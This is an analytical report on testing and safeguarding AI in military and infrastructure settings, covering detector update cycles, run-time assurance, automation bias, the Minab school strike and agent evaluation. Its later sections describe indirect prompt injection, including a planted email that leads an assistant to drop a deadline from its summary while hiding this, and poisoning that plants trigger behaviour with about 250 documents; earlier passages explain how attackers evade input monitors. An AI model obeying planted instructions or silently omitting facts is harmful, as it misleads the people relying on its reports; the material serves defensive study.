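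The main software supplier, Domino Data Lab, makes a larger claim in *Mean time to effect* (2026), that retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment time from 6 months to 6 days. If deployment follows retraining, the two take 12 days in total. Neither figure appears to include the time needed to discover a new kind of mine and collect sonar pictures of it, which may now be the longest part of *L*.

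With the invented miss rates above and an opponent who changes mines once a year, cutting the update time from six months to six days would lower the average miss rate from 32.5% to 5.9%. It is unknown whether AMMO achieved a similar reduction, because neither the Navy nor Domino appears to have published detection rates before and after an update. Campbell said the AI had halved the time needed to search the seabed, but a faster search can still miss mines.

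The Navy has kept paying for the work. *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (Axios, 2025) reported an award to extend AMMO beyond mine hunting. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026), published during the clearance of Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, reported that Domino won a further contract worth up to $99.7 million in late April 2026. A Domino executive said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. That would be a demanding test of the whole cycle, but the executive was describing a hypothetical case.

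### Attackers who change course within seconds

Opponents are also getting faster. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap AI models. The NCSC found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks made without such tools, but had not seen them exploit new kinds of weakness. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed and scale but not to change their goals much.

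The FBI's public notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), reports that AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors began in October or earlier. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a Trump administration order requires the term "super intelligence" for AI. Skinner also reports that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure operators. Neither agency gave a count, so the size of the increase is unclear.

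These attackers mostly break into ordinary computer systems rather than fool AI models, but they still matter for the update cycle. The FBI lists rapid modification of failed requests among the signs of an AI-driven attack. If an attacker can change approach within seconds, *T* is far shorter than any retraining time, and a detector that must learn each new variant will always be behind. Measures that do not depend on recognising the attack, such as taking a pump's controller off the internet, avoid this problem. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

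For now, the tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that later ones may be quieter. A utility that trains an intrusion detector on this autumn's attacks may end up with one that misses quieter attacks. The FBI's lists of suspicious internet addresses also go out of date, because a harmless service may later take over an address that an attacker used.

### The price of a fast update

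In the 60-day paint example, each extra day of testing adds 0.9 percentage points to the average miss rate, which gives owners a strong reason to test less. Suppose an untested update takes 5 days, while a tested one takes 15 and the test catches every fault. The average miss rate is 18.8% with testing and 9.6% without testing if the update works. If a faulty update leaves the detector with a miss rate of 60% until the next cycle, testing lowers the average miss rate only when more than about 18% of updates would be faulty.

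This calculation favours speed because a faulty update does no worse than the old model did against the new paint. Other faults would do more harm. An update could make a drone's detector report civilian vans as military trucks, or make a controller close the wrong valve. Even a much smaller chance of the valve fault would justify ten days of testing.

Fast updates also leave little time to collect evidence. If a system is updated every six days, testers must run about 50 trials a day for each condition to complete the 299 failure-free trials needed for a 1% bound on the failure rate. Trials of the previous version help only if the new version is similar enough. The same question of whether earlier trials still apply arises for AI agents whenever a supplier changes the underlying model.

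An update can also damage performance on old threats. Training on pictures of striped trucks adjusts the same parameters that the detector uses for green ones, so the detector may get worse at finding green trucks. An opponent who notices can go back to using green trucks. Developers reduce this risk by training on a mixture of old and new examples, which takes longer and requires them to keep the old data.

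Poisoning is harder to guard against because the field data that make an update useful come partly from the opponent. Rubinstein and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2009 with a detector that learned a baseline of normal traffic on a large network. An attacker who added moderate amounts of extra traffic before retraining could shift that baseline and make a later attack more likely to go undetected. Spreading the extra traffic over several rounds of retraining made the change harder to notice.

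A simple detector might treat last week's traffic as normal and raise an alarm when this week's is more than 10% higher. An attacker who increases traffic by 9% a week would never trigger the alarm, but traffic would nearly double in eight weeks. A second alarm that compares traffic with the level two months earlier would catch this, although real growth in demand would sometimes trigger it too.

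An opponent could mislead a retrained model even if every label is checked, by scattering harmless objects shaped like a new mine across the seabed. Sailors would correctly label the objects harmless, and the model might learn to ignore that shape. Engineers can limit the damage by capping the share of training data from any one place and by testing each version of the model on data from a source the opponent cannot reach, such as the Navy's practice mines.

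### Releasing an update in stages

Regression tests are a fixed set of earlier cases that every new version must pass. For the vehicle detector, they would include green trucks, striped trucks and any vehicle that an earlier version missed in the field. Each group needs its own pass mark, so that a gain on striped trucks cannot offset a loss on green ones. Old threats should stay in the set even after they disappear from the battlefield, since an opponent can bring them back.

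The developer can then run the new version alongside the old one without letting it control anything. Analysts save labelling by examining only the pictures on which the two versions disagree, but they will not find a truck that both versions miss. Next, a few drones or pumping stations use the new version in operation. Such a small trial catches only common faults, since twenty independent flights without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

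Staged release keeps systems outside the first group on the old model for longer. If a tenth of the drones get the update on day 5 and the rest on day 15, the average miss rate in the paint example is 17.8%, only slightly below the 18.8% for updating every drone on day 15. The early group is therefore more useful as a test than as protection. An owner under heavy attack may reasonably shorten the stages for a detector that only advises an operator, and keep them long for software that moves a valve.

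Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one fails. The device must store that version itself, because the data link may be down when the fault appears. Rolling back also restores the weakness that the update was meant to fix, so an intruder who can trigger a rollback can make a drone miss striped trucks again. The device should therefore accept a rollback only from someone authorised to order it. If the fault came from poisoned data, the previous version may contain some of the same data, and the owner may have to go back several versions and retrain. The owner can do this only with a record of which data went into each version.

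## What stops a failure of the AI from becoming a failure of the mission or the plant?

Rolling back a faulty update takes time, during which a drone or a pump acts on the model's wrong answers. Engineers therefore put safeguards around the model, though an opponent can attack these too. They include simple controllers that can overrule the model, monitors for unfamiliar inputs, second detectors and human supervisors.

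### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at almost nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this case to introduce run-time assurance, which checks a controller's commands while the system is operating. Here the controller was a pilot, but it could be a neural network. The method works as follows:

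1. Engineers state a safety condition in physical terms, for example that a drone must stay above 100 metres.
2. They design a backup controller with one job, such as levelling out, and keep it simple enough to verify.
3. Many times a second, a monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the drone above 100 metres if it took over.
4. While the answer is yes with some margin, the main controller's commands pass through unchanged.
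5. When the margin runs out, the backup takes over, and it returns control once the danger has passed.

The monitor has to predict because a drone at 110 metres may already be diving too fast to recover. If the drone descends at speed *v*, the backup needs *t* seconds to react and can slow the descent at a rate *a*, then

takeover height = minimum height + *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

If the reaction time is 0.5 seconds and the drone slows at 10 metres per second squared, the backup must take over at a height of 160 metres when the drone is diving at 30 metres a second. At 60 metres a second, it must take over at 310 metres.

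The monitor does not depend on how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. This is a large advantage for an owner who updates a model every few days. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

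Auto GCAS, which contains no machine learning, has a long record. According to Air Combat Command, tests that ended in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent, this puts an upper bound of 0.18% on the failure rate. If pull-ups on the same flight tend to succeed or fail together, the bound could be as high as 2.9%. Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The count depends on what qualifies as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot* reports that the Air Force credits the software in all three F-22 incidents, but its developer, Lockheed Martin, is sure of only one.

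### A pilot who tries to break the limits

A harder test took place in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that an AI can also fly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, had a human pilot deliberately try to break the safety limits. Their system blends the two sets of commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command, where *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

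Here *h* is roughly the smallest safety margin the jet would have if the backup took over now, and *β* sets how early the system intervenes. If *h* is measured in hundreds of metres and *β* is 1, the backup has 5% of control at a margin of 300 metres, 37% at 100 metres and all of it at zero.

The system passed all 14 tests. It kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a closed area, even while the pilot was rolling towards it. The measured g-force did exceed its limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in more complicated ways than the aircraft model assumed. Near the altitude limits, the jet also bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

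Fourteen successes alone would only put an upper bound of about 19% on the failure rate, so most of the confidence must come from the mathematical proof. That proof treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from its model.

The pilot tried to break the limits only through the controls, but an opponent could falsify the information the monitor uses. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital map of the terrain. If a false satellite signal shifts the aircraft's calculated position by a kilometre, the monitor may check its path against the wrong part of the map. A drone's monitor needs at least one source of height or position that the spoofing cannot affect.

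Monitors can also interfere with one another. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a neural-network flight controller with three safeguards, one of them a human safety pilot. The automatic collision monitor has to act within the limits of the other two, or they will intervene first.

### Shutting down a plant

Many industrial plants have an independent shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and valves. In a simple invented case, an AI controls the water flowing into a tank, and a float switch near the top closes the inlet valve through a separate relay. The tank overflows only if both fail:

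overflows per year = times per year the water reaches the switch × chance that the switch fails

If the AI lets the water reach the switch twice a year and the switch fails 1% of the time, the tank overflows about once in 50 years. If a bad update makes the AI let the water reach the switch ten times as often, the tank overflows about once in five years. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

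This calculation is useless if an intruder disables the switch before overfilling the tank. In 2017 attackers installed malware known as Triton in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The intrusion was discovered after some of the controllers shut the plant down. A float switch with no network connection is much harder to reach. The switch also has to measure the level itself, because if it used the AI's level meter, one false reading could defeat both the AI and the switch.

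Shutting down isn't always safe either. A waterworks that stops for two days may leave a hospital without water, and that outcome may be enough for an opponent.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Run-time assurance works when engineers can express danger as a measurable quantity, such as height, pressure or distance, but they can't write an equation that distinguishes a tank from a bus. A partial substitute is a monitor that estimates whether an input resembles the training data. One design converts each picture into a list of numbers and measures the distance to the nearest training pictures. Another compares several models and raises an alarm when they disagree. The simplest uses the model's confidence score, which is a weak guide because a model can give a high score to an input unlike anything in its training data.

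Testers score such monitors on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. One measure is AUC, which is also used for the plant detectors and is 0.5 for guessing. AUC combines all possible thresholds, but an operator has to choose one, so testers also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

As in malware detection, a monitor's false alarms can outnumber its real ones. If it wrongly flags 10% of familiar pictures, and 1% of all pictures are unfamiliar, only about 9% of its alarms are real. Its test score also depends on which unfamiliar pictures are used. A monitor for tank pictures can easily flag a photograph of a cat, but a new type of tank is much harder to flag.

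The monitor flags unfamiliar inputs, which are not always the ones the detector gets wrong. It may flag a striped truck that the detector recognises and pass a green truck that the detector misses. The owner therefore needs to know what share of the detector's errors the monitor catches, which AUC does not measure.

An attacker can search for a change that fools the detector while keeping the monitor's alarm score low. Erba and colleagues attacked plant monitors of this kind with falsified readings, which greatly reduced detection. An attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose. If every alarm passes control to a slower fallback procedure, harmless but odd-looking inputs can keep the system in that slower mode. A test should therefore measure how often an attacker gets past the monitor and how often an attacker can force the fallback.

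### A system that checks its own condition

The white paper *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), from the German research institute fortiss, proposes combining such checks. A military AI system would continuously assess its computing power, energy, communication links and confidence. If it left its tested range while not under human control, a cautious fallback specified in advance would take over. Control would return to the operator as soon as the link or the confidence recovered.

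Many civilian systems stop when conditions fall outside the tested range, but Sofia and colleagues note that in defence, stopping can itself be a mission failure. For example, a drone that lands when its link drops may land among enemy troops. Sofia and colleagues therefore propose letting a system adjust the level of risk it accepts during a mission.

An opponent could exploit that adjustment by applying pressure until the system accepts a risky action. The four checks are also not equally reliable. A voltmeter can measure the battery independently of the camera, but confidence comes from the model under attack, which may be confidently wrong. If control returns as soon as the link recovers, a jammer could keep changing who is in charge by repeatedly interrupting the link. Requiring the link to stay up for, say, 30 seconds before the handover would limit this.

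The white paper presents a plan and does not report test results for the complete system. It schedules the assurance tools for 2027–2029 and the trials under realistic operational conditions for 2029–2030.

### Two detectors with the same blind spot

If two detectors each miss 5% of vehicles and their misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle 0.25% of the time. Usually some misses have a shared cause, such as fog. Let *m* be each detector's miss rate and *s* the share of misses with a shared cause. Then, approximately,

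both miss = *s* × *m* + ((1 − *s*) × *m*)²

If two detectors each miss 5% of cases and 30% of those misses have a shared cause, both detectors miss about 1.6% of cases (1.5% + 0.12%). That is more than six times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent. Adding a third detector with the same shared cause barely helps.

| Share of misses with a shared cause | Two detectors both miss | Three detectors all miss |
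|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

As with unusual paint, these figures hold only if the shared cause occurs by chance. If the cause is a type of net that hides vehicles from both detectors, an opponent can put it on every vehicle, and both detectors will miss them all.

Two models trained on the same pictures are likely to share weaknesses even if their designs differ. Erba and colleagues' false readings also worked against two detectors of other designs. Pairing a camera with a radar works better because an opponent has to change both how a vehicle looks and how it reflects radio waves. But the two sensors may still share a power supply or a processor, or rely on the same false position signal, and a metal cage on the vehicle may change both the picture and the radar echo.

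Testers can check for shared causes of failure by running both detectors on the same vehicles. In 1,000 trials, two independent detectors that each miss 5% of vehicles would both miss the same vehicle two or three times on average. If they both miss it 16 times, joint failures are about six times as common as multiplying the separate miss rates would suggest.

### People who trust the machine

A human reviewer can act as a second detector, but experiments suggest that people who use an automated aid depend heavily on it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed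 it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to rely on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

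Neither experiment involved soldiers or plant operators, so the exact rates will not apply to them. As an illustration, suppose an AI misses 5% of vehicles and a reviewer catches 97% of those misses. Together they miss 0.15% of vehicles. If the reviewer relies on the AI and catches only 59% of its misses, together they miss about 2%. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer should keep their judgement more independent, but it takes longer, and saving time is often the reason for using AI.

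### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a toll of 182, according to the Californian broadcaster KEYT.

Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and over-reliance on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes.

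US databases listed the site as a military facility, although walls had apparently separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In Bloomberg's account, the main warning never arrived, although press reports mention ignored warnings. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

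Some Maven users reportedly expected the software to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why they did. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time for further checks. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch.

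Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature that rechecks intelligence for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. Semafor's March article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working from outdated information.

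Maven also used Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

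KEYT reports that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg story that officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

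If the press accounts are right, the database already had the wrong label for the school, and the software and its users relied on it. There is no public evidence that a model mistook the school for a base. A second reviewer reading the same record would probably have missed this kind of shared-cause failure, but a check against a recent image or a public map could have caught it.

Combining databases might have helped, since the analyst's note was in a separate system. But *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, so a wrong record in it may now affect more users at once. Faster targeting also increases the harm, even if accuracy stays the same. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, the 13,000 targets that US and Israeli forces struck in the first month would include 13 errors on average.

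Palantir's new check could also lead users to rely more on the software if they assume it catches everything. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one will check the answer afterwards. Without such checks, a military cannot tell whether its tools reduce errors or add to them.

### Taking over by hand

In a control room, the last fallback is usually an operator who runs the plant manually. But as Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation*, operators lose skills they don't use, and they take over mainly when something unusual has happened and they need those skills most. An operator who works 1,800 hours a year beside an AI that runs the plant 99% of the time gets about 18 hours of manual practice a year, much of it during faults.

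Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failures without the automation. This suggests that control room operators need to practise both turning the right valve and working out what the plant is doing when the screens are wrong.

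Manual operation can work well when crews are prepared for it. After attackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015, workers went to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. A grid run by an AI could be harder for operators to take over, because a long series of switching actions, like those of Baidu's competition agent, would leave it in a layout that no person had chosen. Drills should therefore start from grid states that the AI has produced.

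## What changes when the system is a language model or an agent?

Baidu's grid agent chose from a fixed list of actions, so testers could name everything it might do in a single step. An agent built on a large language model can read reports, search databases, run other programs and hand work to other agents, and nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Armed forces and utilities have begun to use such agents, but most published test methods predate them.

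### What armies and utilities use them for

Claude was already in use with Palantir's Maven system when the Iran war began. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a broader system, Agent Network. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The system builds on Palantir's earlier work and on software from a newer company, Lumbra.

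The department says Agent Network will not select or strike targets by itself and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but its announcement contains no test results. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. A commander who chooses among three options still depends on the agents' choice of what to leave out, and press accounts of the Minab strike already blame over-reliance on software.

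Other military uses are more routine. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, according to Pentagon figures in The Washington Times (2026). *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Google's agents started with office work on unclassified networks. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) described the arrival of two competing models in August.

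Agents have more freedom to act in cyber defence. An Army task force has mapped out an entire cyber protection team made of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The Army also wants agents that carry out defensive actions automatically. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), an Army official warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

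The first uses in infrastructure are more cautious. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator would test Genie, a program that uses generative AI to scan outage reports that engineers otherwise read. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, also in California, has used a similar tool to search its technical documents. In both cases an engineer receives the answer before it can affect any equipment.

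### Model, agent, deployed system

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the model, the agent and the deployed system, which announcements often conflate. The model interprets text and produces more text. An agent is a model plus the software around it, which includes a memory, tools such as database searches, and a loop that feeds the result of each step back into the model. The deployed system also includes the other agents, the operators and the organisation they work in.

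Claude, for example, is a model. It becomes part of an agent when a developer connects it to a ship-tracking database and a file of notes from earlier shifts, and lets it decide which to consult. If officers plan patrols from the agent's summaries and a second agent uses them to order fuel, the deployed system includes both agents and the officers.

A good result for the model is only weak evidence about the rest of the system. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, while each model on its own complied less than 3% of the time.

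### Eight things that testers take for granted

Richard and colleagues collected 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed a dozen experts. They worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test, which gave eight assumptions in four groups. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

| Group | What testers assume | Why agents weaken it |
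|---|---|---|
| Specifiable | Behaviour falls into classes, so one test can stand for many | Similar requests can lead to very different sequences of steps |
| Specifiable | Testers know the kinds of input in advance | The agent chooses what to look up |
| Specifiable | The connected tools and systems are known before use | New tools and agents can join after the test |
| Stable | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so early differences grow |
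| Stable | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes the agent without a new software version |
| Stable | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composable | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text that no specification covers |
| Supervisable | An operator understands the system and can stop it in time | The agent may act too fast, or change too much, for the operator to follow |

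If the agent in use differs from the agent that was tested, the weak point in an assurance case is the argument linking the test results to the claim. The claim may be clear and the results accurate, but the results no longer support the claim.

Some of this applies to simpler systems, since a vehicle detector also receives unfamiliar inputs. Memory makes the larger difference. An agent that stores notes changes every day without anything triggering a new test, whereas a detector changes when its developer releases an update and knows to run the regression tests.

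### A planning agent that remembers

One of the paper's five invented scenarios describes a planning agent at a military headquarters that receives a campaign objective and works out courses of action over a long planning period. It keeps its planning history and changes its priorities without waiting for orders when the enemy moves or the weather changes. Three other agents model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection, and the planning agent merges their work.

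Suppose testers give this agent 50 old campaigns and experienced officers judge 48 of its plans sound. That 96% success rate describes only one run of each campaign. Two staffs who give the agent the same problem may get different plans, even though neither staff has made a mistake.

After three weeks in use, the plans also depend on what the agent has stored, which may include its own earlier guesses. If it now ranks a bridge above a port, a reader can't tell from the plan whether the agent understood new intelligence correctly or misread the commander's intent.

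The merging step can fail even when all three helpers do well. The supply agent's plan might have a brigade arriving on day 3, and the strike agent's plan might have it arriving on day 5. Each part passes its own test, but the combined plan sends the brigade forward two days before its supporting strikes. Staff officers who used to coordinate these parts by talking to each other would probably have noticed the mismatch.

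An officer still has to approve the plan. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit, so a high rate is weak evidence of reliability. They advise recording when and why operators reject a recommendation.

### What an owner can still claim

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support a broad claim such as "the planning agent is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims that better-developed methods might support.

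The simplest approach is to limit the agent's job. An owner might claim only that it drafts supply plans for up to 5,000 troops from four named databases. Makers of self-driving cars set similar limits by listing the roads, weather and speeds their cars can handle, but an enemy's behaviour is much harder to list.

Testers can judge an agent's steps as well as its answer. An agent may reach a sound plan through a lucky guess or by using a record it should not have opened. Checking every step by hand is slow, so developers often have a second language model do it, but these judges are not very dependable. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised false positives by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider such judges suitable for sorting cases but not for certification.

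A third option is to have ordinary program code check each action before the agent carries it out. Like Auto GCAS, the check does not depend on how the main controller works. It could block every order sent to a combat unit without an officer's authorisation, but it could not easily enforce a rule such as "keep the main attack protected", because a programmer would first have to define protection for every situation.

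For an agent with memory, the owner can keep a frozen copy of the version that passed the tests and regularly run it on a sample of live inputs. If the working agent's answers increasingly differ from the copy's, the original tests are becoming weaker evidence about the working agent. The comparison doesn't show which answers are better, since memory is supposed to change them. Richard and colleagues also want evidence to have a named owner and conditions under which it expires. Adding a tool or changing the model could be such a condition, although the Pentagon's deadlines for adopting new models leave little time to repeat the tests.

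The paper's conclusions come from reasoning about public documents, with no new experiments, and secret programmes may already have solved some of the problems it describes. Many of the remedies it surveys are recent proposals that nobody has validated in military command. The paper gives good reason to doubt broad claims about agents, but it does not show that any particular agent is unreliable.

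Supervision is the largest gap. Richard and colleagues identify supervision as a weakened assumption but do not assess how to restore it, because that would require experiments with human operators. Yet the Pentagon relies on human judgement as the main safeguard for Agent Network.

### The same question twice

A language model writes text one piece at a time, usually choosing each piece at random from the likely continuations. Developers can set it to always choose the most likely one, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which repeated runs still differed under settings that users expect to be deterministic. A small early difference can change what an agent looks up next, and then the whole result.

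An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or unpredictably across all of them. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs on 100 tasks. The first always fails the same ten tasks, and the second has a 10% chance of failing any task on any run. Over eight runs, the first succeeds every time on 90 tasks and the second on only about 43. An owner can keep the first agent away from the ten tasks it fails, provided an opponent cannot steer it towards them. The second can fail on any task, but running it several times and comparing the answers would catch many of its errors.

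The most direct military evidence is *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), in which Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth repeatedly asked five models for advice in an invented crisis. All five gave answers that differed in meaning, and some recommended courses of action had little or nothing in common. For most models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than random sampling did. Newer models have overtaken all five, and none was tested with tools or memory, so the experiment shows that the problem exists but not how large it is in today's agents.

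Variation also makes products hard to compare. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs. A buyer who tests two such designs once each may pick the one that did better by chance.

To measure the spread, testers keep the model version, tools and starting memory fixed and repeat each task many times. Ten runs of each of 30 scenarios give less information than 300 independent trials, as did the ten pictures from each of 30 flights. A utility could give a control-room assistant the same alarm log 20 times and count how often it names the same fault. The utility should then repeat the test with the log slightly reworded, because two operators will not describe a fault in the same words.

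### When a document gives the orders

A language model receives both its user's request and the documents it is working on as text, and it cannot reliably tell the two apart. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where the agent will read it, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. The planning agent might encounter such text in a captured document or a partner's report. Checking a document's format does not prevent this, because the injected text can be correctly formatted.

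*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to measure the risk. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and a planted message makes it mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no hint of it in its final answer.

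The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

These models date from 2025, but newer ones remain vulnerable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed on about 0.05% of attacks that an automated attacker typed directly into the chat, and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that the agent read. OpenAI and the competition used different attacks, so their figures do not show which developer's model is safer.

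Even when the success rate per attempt is low, an attacker who keeps trying becomes more likely to succeed at least once. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts at a rate of 0.5%, and after about 18 at 3.77%. Real attempts are not independent, since some tasks are easier to attack than others and a failed attempt may alert the defender. Still, successes in the competition kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

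Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could read the conversation and knew which action to aim for. This holds for the participants' level of access, but a more skilled group might have done better with the same access, and most scenarios excluded successful attacks that left a visible trace. The rates are best read as what these participants achieved under these rules.

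Training can make models more resistant, but adaptive attacks have broken most of the defences researchers have added around them. It is safer to limit what a misled agent can do. An agent that reads outside documents need not also be allowed to send orders, and program code can block any risky action until a person approves it.

Such limits do not catch omissions. If a planted sentence causes the planning agent to leave an enemy ship out of its summary, the agent has taken no forbidden action. A simple program could flag the missing ship by comparing the ships in the summary with those in the incoming reports, but it would not detect an enemy ship that the agent included and described as harmless.

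### A few hundred documents

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker puts documents where a developer will collect them as training data. A model trained on them behaves differently when its input contains a certain phrase, but works normally otherwise.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attacker therefore did not need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would have made large models very hard to poison.

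The experiment undermines the idea that a huge training set is a protection in itself, but it does not show that 250 documents could make a military planning agent favour the enemy. The planted behaviour in the main experiments was harmless, as the models produced gibberish after the phrase. The leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters, and developers filter their data and train the models further before release.

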